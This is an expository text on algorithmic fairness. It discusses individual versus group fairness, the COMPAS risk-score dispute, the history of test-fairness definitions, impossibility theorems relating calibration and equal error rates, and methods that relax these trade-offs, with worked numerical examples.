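Computer scientists often use "individual fairness" for Dwork's condition and "group fairness" for equalities between groups, and assume that a designer has to trade one against the other. Binns describes an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man then fails to get an interview, while women with very similar qualifications get one. He seems to have lost out because the employer put group fairness ahead of individual fairness.

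Binns thinks this is a misunderstanding. Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike leaves open which likenesses count, so applying it requires another principle. One candidate is luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck and acceptable when they come from people's own choices. A designer can build this view into the measure of distance between individuals. Suppose a college believes that unjust obstacles lower the scores of applicants from a disadvantaged group by 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test. It can then treat a score of 1500 from that group as equal to 1600 from another. Dwork and colleagues mention that some colleges already add points in this way.

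A rejected applicant from the other group may still complain that his raw score was higher, but the college rejected him on grounds of individual fairness. If it thought the gap between the groups came from free choices, it could compare raw scores or use a group measure that allows the gap. Binns summarises the options as follows.

| What the decision-maker believes about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
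|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | Distance based on raw scores | Calibration within groups |
| It comes from unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group | Independence |

On this account, the real disagreement is about the causes of inequality and who should bear its effects. A result of Dwork and colleagues supports him. Their condition guarantees nearly equal treatment of two groups exactly when the groups are close together under the chosen distance measure. Groups A and B are each half country and half city, so if only parking matters, any rule that satisfies the condition accepts equal shares of both. If A were 80% country and B only 20%, a distance of 0.3 would let the acceptance rates differ by up to 18 percentage points, because 60% of one group would have to move that distance to make the groups match. Whether fairness to individuals produces equality between groups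 therefore depends on how we measure similarity.

But the two measures in the same row are not interchangeable. Binns expects that, other things being equal, calibration within groups would usually protect a better-qualified applicant much as a distance based on raw scores does. The scores for A and B are an exception, since they are calibrated in both groups but break Dwork's condition. This happened because the insurer used less information about one group, not because of any disagreement about injustice or free choice.

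The bottom row has a similar problem, because a group adjustment corrects for an average. An applicant from the disadvantaged group whose parents paid for a tutor gets the same 100 points as one who worked nights, and a poor applicant from the other group gets none. The college could adjust for each of these circumstances separately, but its decisions might then not be independent of the original groups. Binns accepts that the measures differ in practice and that any such adjustment is a rough consensus. He shows that one person can consistently believe in both kinds of fairness, but a designer who satisfies one measure may still fail the other, even after settling every moral question.

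Binns also considers a demand that neither kind of measure meets, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. Aristotle likewise thought that general rules cannot correctly settle every question about human behaviour. A model that satisfies Dwork's condition still treats everyone with the same recorded features the same way, which Binns regards as group fairness with very small groups. He suggests that anyone who wants justice in the particular case should reconsider using machine learning at all. A human reviewer has the advantage of being able to notice a circumstance missing from the recorded features. But Lippert-Rasmussen's point applies to the reviewer too, because she can interpret that circumstance only by drawing on what she knows of other people.

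The man who missed the interview has a comparative complaint, and the employer can answer it by defending its view of which applicants were alike. If he complains instead that nobody looked properly at his application, the employer cannot answer him by pointing to the other candidates, because it may have neglected their applications too.

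## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an article by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, argued that the risk tool COMPAS was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges used it to help decide whom to release before trial. The article reported that the tool made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate but in very different ways. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, denied that it was racially biased. Both sides used the same records, and their main figures were compatible.

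### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10, with 5 to 7 labelled medium risk and 8 to 10 high. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They counted defendants as flagged if they scored above 4, because the COMPAS developer's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

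| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

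Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than black ones.

The company, now called equivant, based its defence on the last row. Its *Response to ProPublica* appeals to *predictive parity*, which means that flagged people reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. The two sides were dividing the same mistakes by different totals. The 805 black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged are 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the black defendants it flagged. For white defendants the figures are 23% and 41%. ProPublica replied that the company had taken the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

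Some critics thought the reporters' cut-off of 4 was too low and preferred 7. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that the error rates also differ considerably at 7. Differences in age and criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were 1.7 times as high.

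She also worked out how such a gap would affect punishment. If judges gave every flagged defendant an extra year, black defendants who never reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who never reoffended, because the false positive rates differ by 21 percentage points.

### The same argument about school tests

Researchers who study educational tests had a very similar argument in the 1970s. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which people began to ask whether admission and hiring tests discriminated illegally. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if its predictions for some group are consistently too high or too low. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass this check and still be used unfairly. He wanted colleges to admit people from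 each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. COMPAS fails the equivalent standard because it flagged 114 black defendants for every 100 who reoffended, but only 88 white defendants for every 100 who did.

The measures used by both sides in the COMPAS dispute date from this period. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that, of the people who would succeed, a test should select the same share in each group, which amounts to equal false negative rates. Robert Linn described predictive parity in the same year, without recommending it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring both error rates to be equal across groups, but thought this was possible only if the groups had equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that they were wrong. A rule that flags people by lottery has equal error rates whatever the base rates are.

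Richard Darlington had already proved in 1971 that some of these definitions conflict. He rewrote them as rules about how strongly a test score should correlate with group membership. Suppose later success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score.

- Cleary's definition requires a correlation between score and group of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.
- Thorndike's requires 0.2.
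- A third definition, under which group makes no difference to the scores of equally successful people, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- A fourth simply requires zero.

The first three definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or success is uncorrelated with group. Thorndike's figure always lies between the first and the third, but Darlington warned that a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody". Work on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. Cole wrote in 2001 that, after some thirty years of research, no analysis could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

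### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Computer scientists now classify most comparisons between groups under three conditions. Let $A$ be a person's group, $S$ the score and $Y$ the outcome. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and $\mid$ means "among people with the same".

| Condition | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $S \perp A$ | Scores have the same distribution in every group |
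| Separation | $S \perp A \mid Y$ | Among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group |
| Sufficiency | $Y \perp A \mid S$ | Among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group |

If a rule either flags a person or doesn't, independence means that it flags the same share of each group, and separation means that its error rates are the same for each group. Sufficiency means that the share of flagged people who have the outcome is the same in every group, and so is the share of unflagged people who have it. Darlington's first, third and fourth definitions match sufficiency, separation and independence, respectively, when the quantities follow a joint normal distribution.

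Calibration within groups implies sufficiency, which is slightly weaker because it doesn't require scores to be probabilities. COMPAS scores, for example, are whole numbers from 1 to 10. If people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group, an analyst can replace each score with that rate to get a score that is calibrated within groups.

COMPAS flagged 59% of black defendants and 35% of white ones, so it fails independence. It also fails separation because its error rates differ by race. Chouldechova found that it roughly meets sufficiency for race. It fails sufficiency for sex, since ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women labeled high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same label.

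The thousand drivers from the invented portfolio show which combinations are possible. The drivers are grouped into city and country, and the perfect score gives 100% to everyone who will claim and 0% to everyone else.

| Score | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 10% for everyone | yes | yes | no |
| Split: 5% country, 15% city | no | no | yes |
| Perfect: 0% or 100%, always right | no | yes | yes |

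The flat score has the same error rates in both places at any threshold, but drivers who score 10% have a claim rate of 5% in the country and 15% in the city. No score could meet all three conditions for these drivers, and any imperfect score that meets two of them is as uninformative as the flat one.

### Why equal predictive values force unequal error rates

A short calculation by Chouldechova shows why the conflict arises for flags. It concerns a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, for whom a flag has positive predictive value PPV, false positive rate FPR and false negative rate FNR.

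1. $Np$ people have the outcome, and the rule correctly flags $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ of them.
2. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, because PPV is the share of flags that are correct.
3. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $N(1-p)$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

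If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates differ whenever their base rates do, unless one of those factors is zero. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each have a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 300 |
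| Correctly flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged (so that 60% are correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17.1% |

A higher base rate raises the false positive rate in two ways. It increases the number of correct flags, and with PPV fixed, the number of wrong flags grows in proportion. It also reduces the number of people without the outcome, which is the denominator of the false positive rate. *Fairness in machine learning* illustrates this with a tool that uses stride length to guess who is over six feet tall. A stride of a given length is equally good evidence of height for either sex, but more men than women are over six feet. The tool might wrongly flag 20 of the 100 shorter women and 40 of the 80 shorter men, even though it doesn't overestimate men's height.

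In the Broward records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because the base rates were that far apart and the positive predictive values (PPV) were similar, at least one error rate had to differ between the groups. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the black false positive rate to the white one, with the same PPV for both groups, would have required COMPAS to miss about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%.

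*Fairness in machine learning* goes further and says that a calibrated score with a single threshold always gives the group with the higher base rate the higher false positive rate. This is usually true, but there are exceptions. Suppose a calibrated score assigns 95% to half of one group and 5% to the other half, and assigns 60% to half of a second group and zero to the rest. The base rates are then 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 50%, the second group has the higher false positive rate (29% versus 5%) despite its lower base rate, because its outcomes are harder to predict.

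The formula also helps explain the effect of a mistake in the reporters' data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year data set contained too large a share of reoffenders, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changes the error rates, since each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders, but it does change the predictive values. If the overall error rates stayed the same, PPV for all defendants would drop from 61% to about 52%. The finding about false positives still holds, but the tool's flags were right less often than in either side's figures.

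### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result depends on a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that judges can't avoid the conflict by looking at the scores themselves. They consider three requirements for a score given to two groups.

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
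- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

Each requirement is appealing. If a score isn't calibrated within groups, a judge has a reason to interpret the same number differently for black and white defendants. If the average scores of people who will never reoffend differ between groups, those in one group get higher scores although they have done nothing to deserve them.

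The theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. To prove it, let $y$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $x$ the average score of people without it. By assumption, these are the same in both groups. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate $p$, because at each value the score matches the share who have the outcome. Since a share $p$ of the group averages $y$ and the rest average $x$,

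$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p\,(1-y) = (1-p)\,x.$$

This holds for both base rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$(p_1-p_2)(1-y) = -(p_1-p_2)\,x.$$

If the base rates differ, we can divide by $p_1-p_2$ and get $1-y=-x$. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the left side cannot be negative and the right side cannot be positive. Both sides must therefore be zero, so $x=0$ and $y=1$. This means the score is perfect, with 0 for everyone without the outcome and 1 for everyone with it.

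Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and people with the outcome receive an average predicted probability of 60% in both. Calibration then requires the average for people without the outcome to be 40% in the first group and 17.1% in the second.

The proof needs only the average scores of people with the same outcome to match across groups. Separation requires their whole distribution of scores to match, so the proof also rules out combining separation with calibration within groups. It rules out combining separation with sufficiency too, because an analyst can make any sufficient score calibrated by relabeling its values. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three requirements only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

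As *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) points out, predictive parity alone is weaker than sufficiency and allows another exception. Suppose a rule never flags anyone wrongly and misses exactly half of the reoffenders in each group. Its PPV is 100%, its false positive rate is zero and its false negative rate is 50% in every group. It would still fail sufficiency if the base rates were 50% and 30%, because a third of the unflagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 18% in the second.

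### The other two conflicts

Independence and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ, even if prediction is perfect. Under sufficiency, the same share $f(s)$ of people with score $s$ have the outcome in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of $f(s)$ over its members. Under independence, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the base rates must be equal. The perfect score for the drivers violates independence because it gives 100% to the 15% of city drivers and the 5% of country drivers who claim.

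Independence and separation are compatible only if the score is useless. Choose any threshold, and let $u$ be the share of people with the outcome who score above it and $v$ the share of people without the outcome who do. Under separation, these shares are the same in both groups. The total share above the threshold in a group with base rate $p$ is

$$p\,u + (1-p)\,v = v + p\,(u-v).$$

Independence requires this total to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, $u$ must equal $v$. Since this is true at every threshold, people who will have the outcome get the same distribution of scores as people who won't.

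Smola and Smola apply this to the popular remedy of removing all traces of group membership from the data before building a predictor. Features that satisfy both independence and separation carry no information about the outcome, so a predictor that uses only those features cannot tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

This second proof works only when the outcome is yes-or-no. Suppose an insurer predicts whether a driver will have no claim, a small claim or a large one. Small claims are equally common in the city and the country, but large claims are more common in the city. A score that identified exactly the drivers with small claims would be informative and would satisfy both independence and separation. An insurer would be unlikely to want such a score, though, because it doesn't distinguish drivers with large claims from drivers with none.

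### What the proofs assume

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues assumes that base rates differ, that prediction is imperfect, and that the recorded outcomes are the ones that matter. The first two assumptions are nearly always true, because two groups rarely have exactly the same base rate and predictions of human behaviour are far from perfect. The COMPAS risk categories correctly ranked two randomly chosen defendants about 64% of the time in ProPublica's analysis.

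Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions but don't guarantee it. Groups A and B in the invented portfolio had equal base rates and calibrated scores, yet the insurer's false positive rate was 100% in B and 47% in A.

The proofs don't assume that anyone intended to discriminate or that the predictor uses race, and COMPAS does not use it. A gap in error rates is therefore not enough to show bad intent. But the theorem doesn't rule out bad intent either, because a designer can discriminate deliberately and still produce a calibrated score, as in the example of the bank that scored people by zip code.

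The conflict does not depend on machine learning either. Kleinberg and colleagues emphasise that it applies equally to human decision-makers. A judge whose intuitive risk estimates were calibrated for black and white defendants would face it, as would a college using a paper test from 1971.

More data won't remove the conflict unless it makes prediction perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds even when the predictor has the exact rate of the outcome among people with each combination of features and can assign scores partly at random.

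The mathematics is the same whether base rates differ because of poverty, past discrimination or free choices. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who wrote in 1961 that no test score can "reveal the origin of the behavior it reflects".

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

The theorem applies to recorded outcomes, but people usually want to know about the events behind the records. Thorndike complained that earlier discussions of test fairness had treated grades as a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure of success. Arrests are a much worse measure of crime than grades are of success. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded in the Broward data as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught.

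An invented example shows how misleading the records can be when police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 500 reoffend, and a rule flags 300 of the reoffenders and 100 of the others. Police catch 90% of reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second. These rates are the same for flagged and unflagged reoffenders, and police never arrest anyone innocent.

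| | Police catch 90% | Police catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded base rate | 45% | 30% |
| True false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 130/550 = 24% | 220/700 = 31% |
| True positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |
| Recorded positive predictive value | 270/400 = 68% | 180/400 = 45% |

The rule treats the groups identically, and the conditions do not conflict because the true base rates are equal. But an auditor with only the arrest records would find unequal base rates, predictive values and false positive rates. The unequal false positive rates would make the rule look unfair to the group whose offenders the police catch less often, since more of the correct flags in that group would look like mistakes.

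Changing the rule to fit the records would make matters worse, because a score calibrated to arrests would average 45% in one group and 30% in the other, although the two groups reoffend equally often. Errors in the records can also hide a real difference. If 30% of one group reoffended and the police caught them all, while 50% of the other group reoffended and the police caught 60% of them, both groups would have a recorded base rate of 30%.

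Better records would remove the conflict in Broward County only if the groups' true reoffending rates were equal. If those rates differed at all, the same theorem would apply to the true outcomes. The example also doesn't show in which direction the Broward figures are wrong. Police also arrest innocent people, which makes some wrong flags look correct, and COMPAS scores may themselves depend on earlier arrests.

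*Fairness in machine learning* notes that a court's decision can also affect whether a defendant reoffends. If a judge jails a man because of his high score, he may appear in the records as a false positive even if he would have committed a crime had he been free.

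## How large the conflict is and what relaxes it

When base rates differ, calibration within groups conflicts with equal error rates, but the theorem that proves this for scores does not show how far a score must fall short. A court choosing a risk tool would want to know whether the gap has to be half a percentage point or twenty, and whether the court can choose where the gap appears. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an equation that answers much of this for yes-or-no outcomes.

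### The accounting identity

The equation holds for any score that is calibrated over the whole population, even if it is not calibrated within each group. It adds two kinds of gap between two groups. *Miscalibration* at a given score is the difference between the groups in how often people with that score have the outcome. *Imbalance* at a given outcome is the difference between the groups in the average score of people with that outcome.

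Each gap has a weight, which is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by the two groups' shares of those people. If only one group ever receives a score of 30%, there is nobody to compare its members with, so the weight is zero. Let $C$ be the weighted sum of miscalibration and $B$ the weighted sum of imbalance, and let $G$ be 1 for members of the first group and 0 for members of the second. Then

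$$B + C = \text{Brier score} \times \big[P(G=1 \mid Y=1) - P(G=1 \mid Y=0)\big].$$

The bracket is the first group's share of the people who have the outcome, minus its share of the people who don't. Elzayn and Goldin call the whole right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If every gap is zero, the right-hand side must be zero too, so either prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, as in the original theorem.

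The proof uses the law of total covariance. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. The law splits it into the average covariance among people who share some third characteristic $W$, and the covariance between the averages of those sets of people:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(U,V) = E[\operatorname{Cov}(U,V \mid W)] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(E[U \mid W],\, E[V \mid W]\big).$$

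Since $G$ is always 0 or 1, its covariance with any quantity is the gap between the groups' averages of that quantity times the product of the groups' shares, which gives the weights.

1. Sort people by score. In a calibrated score, the average outcome at each score is the score itself, so $\operatorname{Cov}(Y,G) = C + \operatorname{Cov}(S,G)$.
2. Sort people by outcome. This gives $\operatorname{Cov}(S,G) = B + \operatorname{Cov}(E[S \mid Y], E[G \mid Y])$.
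3. Let $D$ be the bracket in the identity, and let $d$ be the average score of people with the outcome minus that of people without it. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\operatorname{Cov}(Y,G) = \operatorname{Var}(Y)\,D$, and the last term in step 2 is $\operatorname{Var}(Y)\,d\,D$. Therefore $B + C = \operatorname{Var}(Y)(1-d)\,D$.
4. Calibration makes $d$ equal to $\operatorname{Var}(S)/\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, so $\operatorname{Var}(Y)(1-d) = \operatorname{Var}(Y) - \operatorname{Var}(S)$. This is uncertainty minus resolution, which is the Brier score of a calibrated score.

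If two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, the first group contains 500 of the 800 people with the outcome (62.5%) and 500 of the 1,200 without it (41.7%), so $D$ is 0.208.

| Score | Brier score | Total | Miscalibration | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for everyone | 0.24 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0 |
| Each person's group rate | 0.23 | 0.0479 | 0 | 0.0479 |
| Calibrated in each group, averaging 60% for people with the outcome | 0.16 | 0.0333 | 0 | 0.0333 |

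The first two scores have almost the same total, but they are unfair to different people. Suppose the outcome is a crime. If everyone scores 40%, members of the second group can object that the score overstates their risk by ten points. If everyone scores their group's rate, a member of the first group who will never offend can object that she scores 50% while her counterpart in the second group scores 30%. Replacing the first score with the second moves the complaint from one group to the other, so the budget does not measure unfairness to one particular group.

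### Tests on the COMPAS records

Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on the Broward County records, leaving out race and adding the other features step by step. They recalibrated each model and found that the measured total closely matched the total given by the identity. As the models gained features and accuracy, the total fell, its division between miscalibration and imbalance shifted, and some components changed sign. Three other data sets, on incomes, credit and bank marketing, gave similar results.

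They then tried standard fairness methods from two software libraries. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other. These methods also tended to reduce accuracy, which increased the total. When Elzayn and Goldin penalised a model only for imbalance among reoffenders, the imbalance among the other COMPAS defendants reversed direction. In some of the other data sets, both imbalances decreased.

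A version of the identity for flags can divide up the total in ProPublica's figures. It treats a flag as a score of 62% and no flag as a score of 32%, because those are the shares of flagged and unflagged defendants who reoffended.

| Gap between black and white defendants | Size | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending among the flagged | 3.8 points | 0.0038 |
| Reoffending among the unflagged | 6.1 points | 0.0078 |
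| Share flagged among reoffenders | 19.7 points | 0.0062 |
| Share flagged among non-reoffenders | 21.4 points | 0.0085 |
| Total | | 0.0263 |

The company based its defence on the first row, where the gap is smallest. But 35% of unflagged black defendants reoffended, compared with 29% of unflagged white defendants, and that gap contributes twice as much to the total as the first. Miscalibration makes up 44% of the total and imbalance 56%. The large gaps in the last two rows add less than one might expect because a flag raises the score by only 30 points.

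### Whether accuracy and fairness go together

Elzayn and Goldin argue that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements, although people often assume that a designer has to give up accuracy to gain fairness. In a given population $D$ is fixed, so a more accurate score has a smaller total. A change that leaves accuracy the same can only reduce one kind of gap by increasing the other.

This is true of the total but not of each part. In the example, replacing a score of 40% for everyone with the group rates improves accuracy slightly but raises imbalance from zero to 0.0479, so anyone who cares only about imbalance should prefer the less accurate score.

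The terms in the identity can also be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Groups A and B in the insurer's portfolio both have a base rate of 10%, which makes the total exactly zero. The insurer scores A's drivers by where they park and gives everyone in B a score of 10%. In A, drivers who will claim score 12.5% on average, and those who won't score 9.7%. After weighting, the gaps between A and B for these two kinds of driver are equal and opposite. An insurer could report a total of zero while refusing every driver in B. Elzayn and Goldin say they don't consider such offsets ethically acceptable just because they are mathematically possible, and that a regulator could limit the largest gap instead.

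Accuracy does conflict with other measures of fairness. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) compares groups by the ratio of their average errors. If one group is inherently harder to predict, equalising the groups' errors raises the overall error to at least the lowest level possible for that group. For the thousand drivers, the best possible Brier score is 0.0475 in the country and 0.1275 in the city. Equalising the two would raise the overall score from 0.0875 to at least 0.1275, making predictions worse for country drivers without improving them for city drivers.

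### Equalising one error rate

A designer who insists on calibration within groups can still equalise one kind of error between groups. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) do this by taking the group with the smaller error and replacing the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's average score. The scores remain calibrated but become less informative, and the designer can adjust the share of scores replaced until the errors match.

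Suppose a fairly accurate score is calibrated in both groups from the example, and people without the outcome have an average score of 20% in the first group and 10% in the second. If half of the second group receive that group's overall average score of 30% instead of their own scores, the average for people without the outcome in that group rises to 20%, the same as in the first.

| | First group | Second group, before | Second group, after |
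|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without the outcome | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Average score with the outcome | 80% | 77% | 53% |

Nobody in the first group benefits. The gap among people with the outcome grows from 3 to 27 points, and the total in the identity rises from 0.0177 to 0.0250. Someone in the second group whose record justified a score of 2% might get 30% because of a random draw.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method makes fewer errors if the first group's score cannot be improved and both scores must be calibrated, though another method might choose the victims less arbitrarily. They find these results troubling and suggest that designers may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

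Even the lottery does not always work, as Pleiss and colleagues found when they tried to give black and white non-reoffenders in the COMPAS data the same average score. White non-reoffenders had the lower average, and giving every white defendant the overall white average would still not have raised it enough. Their recommended remedy is again better data about the group with the larger errors.

### Calibrated scores with equal errors in the decisions

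Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, removed the difference in error rates from COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated. They required equal error rates only in the decisions made by applying a known cut-off to the scores, whereas Pleiss and colleagues compared average scores.

For example, a rule might flag, in both groups, 80% of people with the outcome and 20% of people without it.

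| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 140 |
| Share of flagged people with the outcome | 80% | 63% |
| Share of unflagged people with the outcome | 20% | 10% |

The last two rows can be used as scores. Flagged people score 80% in the first group and 63% in the second, while unflagged people score 20% and 10%. These scores are calibrated in both groups. A judge who detains everyone above 50% will reproduce the rule, with its equal error rates, without knowing anyone's group. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this is possible whenever, in each group, the share of people with the outcome is at least the cut-off among those flagged and below it among those not flagged.

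The theorem still applies to the scores. People with the outcome have an average score of 68% in the first group and 52% in the second, but at this cut-off the difference doesn't affect anyone's treatment. It would if the judge changed the cut-off to 70%, because the judge would then detain the same 500 people in the first group and nobody in the second. Reich and Vijaykumar can allow for a range of cut-offs, but then fewer combinations of error rates are possible and the scores are less accurate.

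The rule also flags 50% of the first group and 38% of the second, so it fails independence. Smola and Smola prove a lower limit for this conflict. The gap between the groups in the share flagged, plus the larger of their gaps in true and false positive rates, is at least the gap in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates within either group. Here that limit is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points, which equals the gap between 50% and 38%.

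Reich and Vijaykumar also tested their method on a simulated lender, using an American household survey with over 1,800 features. The lender wanted to be about 90% sure of repayment. With the most accurate scores, it approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66.1% of those without. With the adjusted scores, it approved 72.7% of creditworthy applicants in each group. The lender's loss, an index of the cost of its mistakes, rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving out sensitive features, a common alternative, raised the loss to 0.591 and lowered the approval rates to 60.3% for creditworthy applicants with higher education and 51.8% for those without.

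The method needs informative data, and it has to assign some scores partly at random. It also depends on hiding the original scores, because a lender who could see them would make more money by ignoring the adjusted ones.

### Small tolerances and weighted compromises

Most organisations don't need error rates to match exactly between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted how many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value are possible when each may differ a little between groups. Counting in steps of one percentage point, they found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were possible as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than about twenty points.

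Many possible combinations are not necessarily many useful ones. For false positives, false negatives and overall accuracy, Bell and colleagues give a formula for the share of all pairs of error rates that are possible. If $\gamma$ is the tolerance and $\Delta$ the gap in base rates, the share is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\Delta} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and accuracy, true positive rates and false positive rates may each differ between them by up to five points, 75% of the possible pairs of true and false positive rates are allowed. But half of those pairs belong to rules that do worse than a lottery. The tolerance helps much less when predictive value replaces accuracy. For a rule that catches about 60% of people with the outcome, five points are enough only if roughly three in four of its flags are correct, compared with about three in five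 for COMPAS.

Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real data sets, covering 32 combinations of outcome and group. In all but three, they found a set of people whose selection would nearly equalise all three measures. The exceptions included a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they searched, so their results show that such sets exist, but not whether a model could find them from the information available beforehand.

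They found solutions more easily when a rule selected few people, partly because such a rule has a low false positive rate in every group. Rates of 1% and 5% are within five percentage points of each other, although the second is five times the first. Than prefers ratios for this reason.

A designer can also accept larger gaps and decide how to distribute them. The method in *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) starts with three versions of each group's scores: one calibrated, one balanced among people without the outcome, and one balanced among people with it. The user gives each version a weight, and the method finds the distribution of scores with the smallest weighted distance from the three. Distance here is how far scores have to move to turn one distribution into another, a measure from the mathematics of optimal transport.

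If one condition gets 100% of the weight, the scores meet it exactly but may do worse on the other two. A mixture of weights generally meets none of the three exactly. Zehlike and colleagues can't rule out a mixture that makes all three worse, but they found none in tests on synthetic data, COMPAS data and product rankings from the online retailer Zalando.

They argue for compromise on legal grounds. Courts often have to balance conflicting rights, and may not accept a tool that fulfils one completely and ignores another. This is a reasonable answer to Pleiss and colleagues' advice to choose one criterion. But compromising on calibration has a practical drawback that a compromise between two people's interests need not have. A judge who knows that scores are miscalibrated may correct for the defendant's group, and so undo the adjustment.

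### Outcomes with more than two values

The identity has a more general form for outcomes such as costs, where the conflict can disappear. Elzayn and Goldin give an example that can be adapted to insurance. Suppose drivers' yearly costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 euros. The insurer knows only whether each driver will cost more than 5,000 euros, so it predicts 2,500 euros for the lower-cost half and 7,500 for the higher-cost half. The first group makes up 10% of the lower-cost half and 90% of the higher-cost half, but within each half its members cost the same on average as everyone else.

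These predictions are calibrated in both groups, and drivers with the same cost always get the same prediction. Yet the groups' average costs are 7,000 and 3,000 euros, and the predictions are far from perfect. The insurer lacks information only about differences within each half, which are unrelated to group.

Elzayn and Goldin's conditions for such cases require the features to reveal, without error, everything about the outcome that is connected with group membership. When the outcome is yes-or-no and base rates are unequal, this means revealing the outcome itself, so only a perfect predictor would meet the conditions. Real insurers are unlikely to meet them when predicting costs either, because an insurer that sometimes put a driver in the wrong half would violate them.

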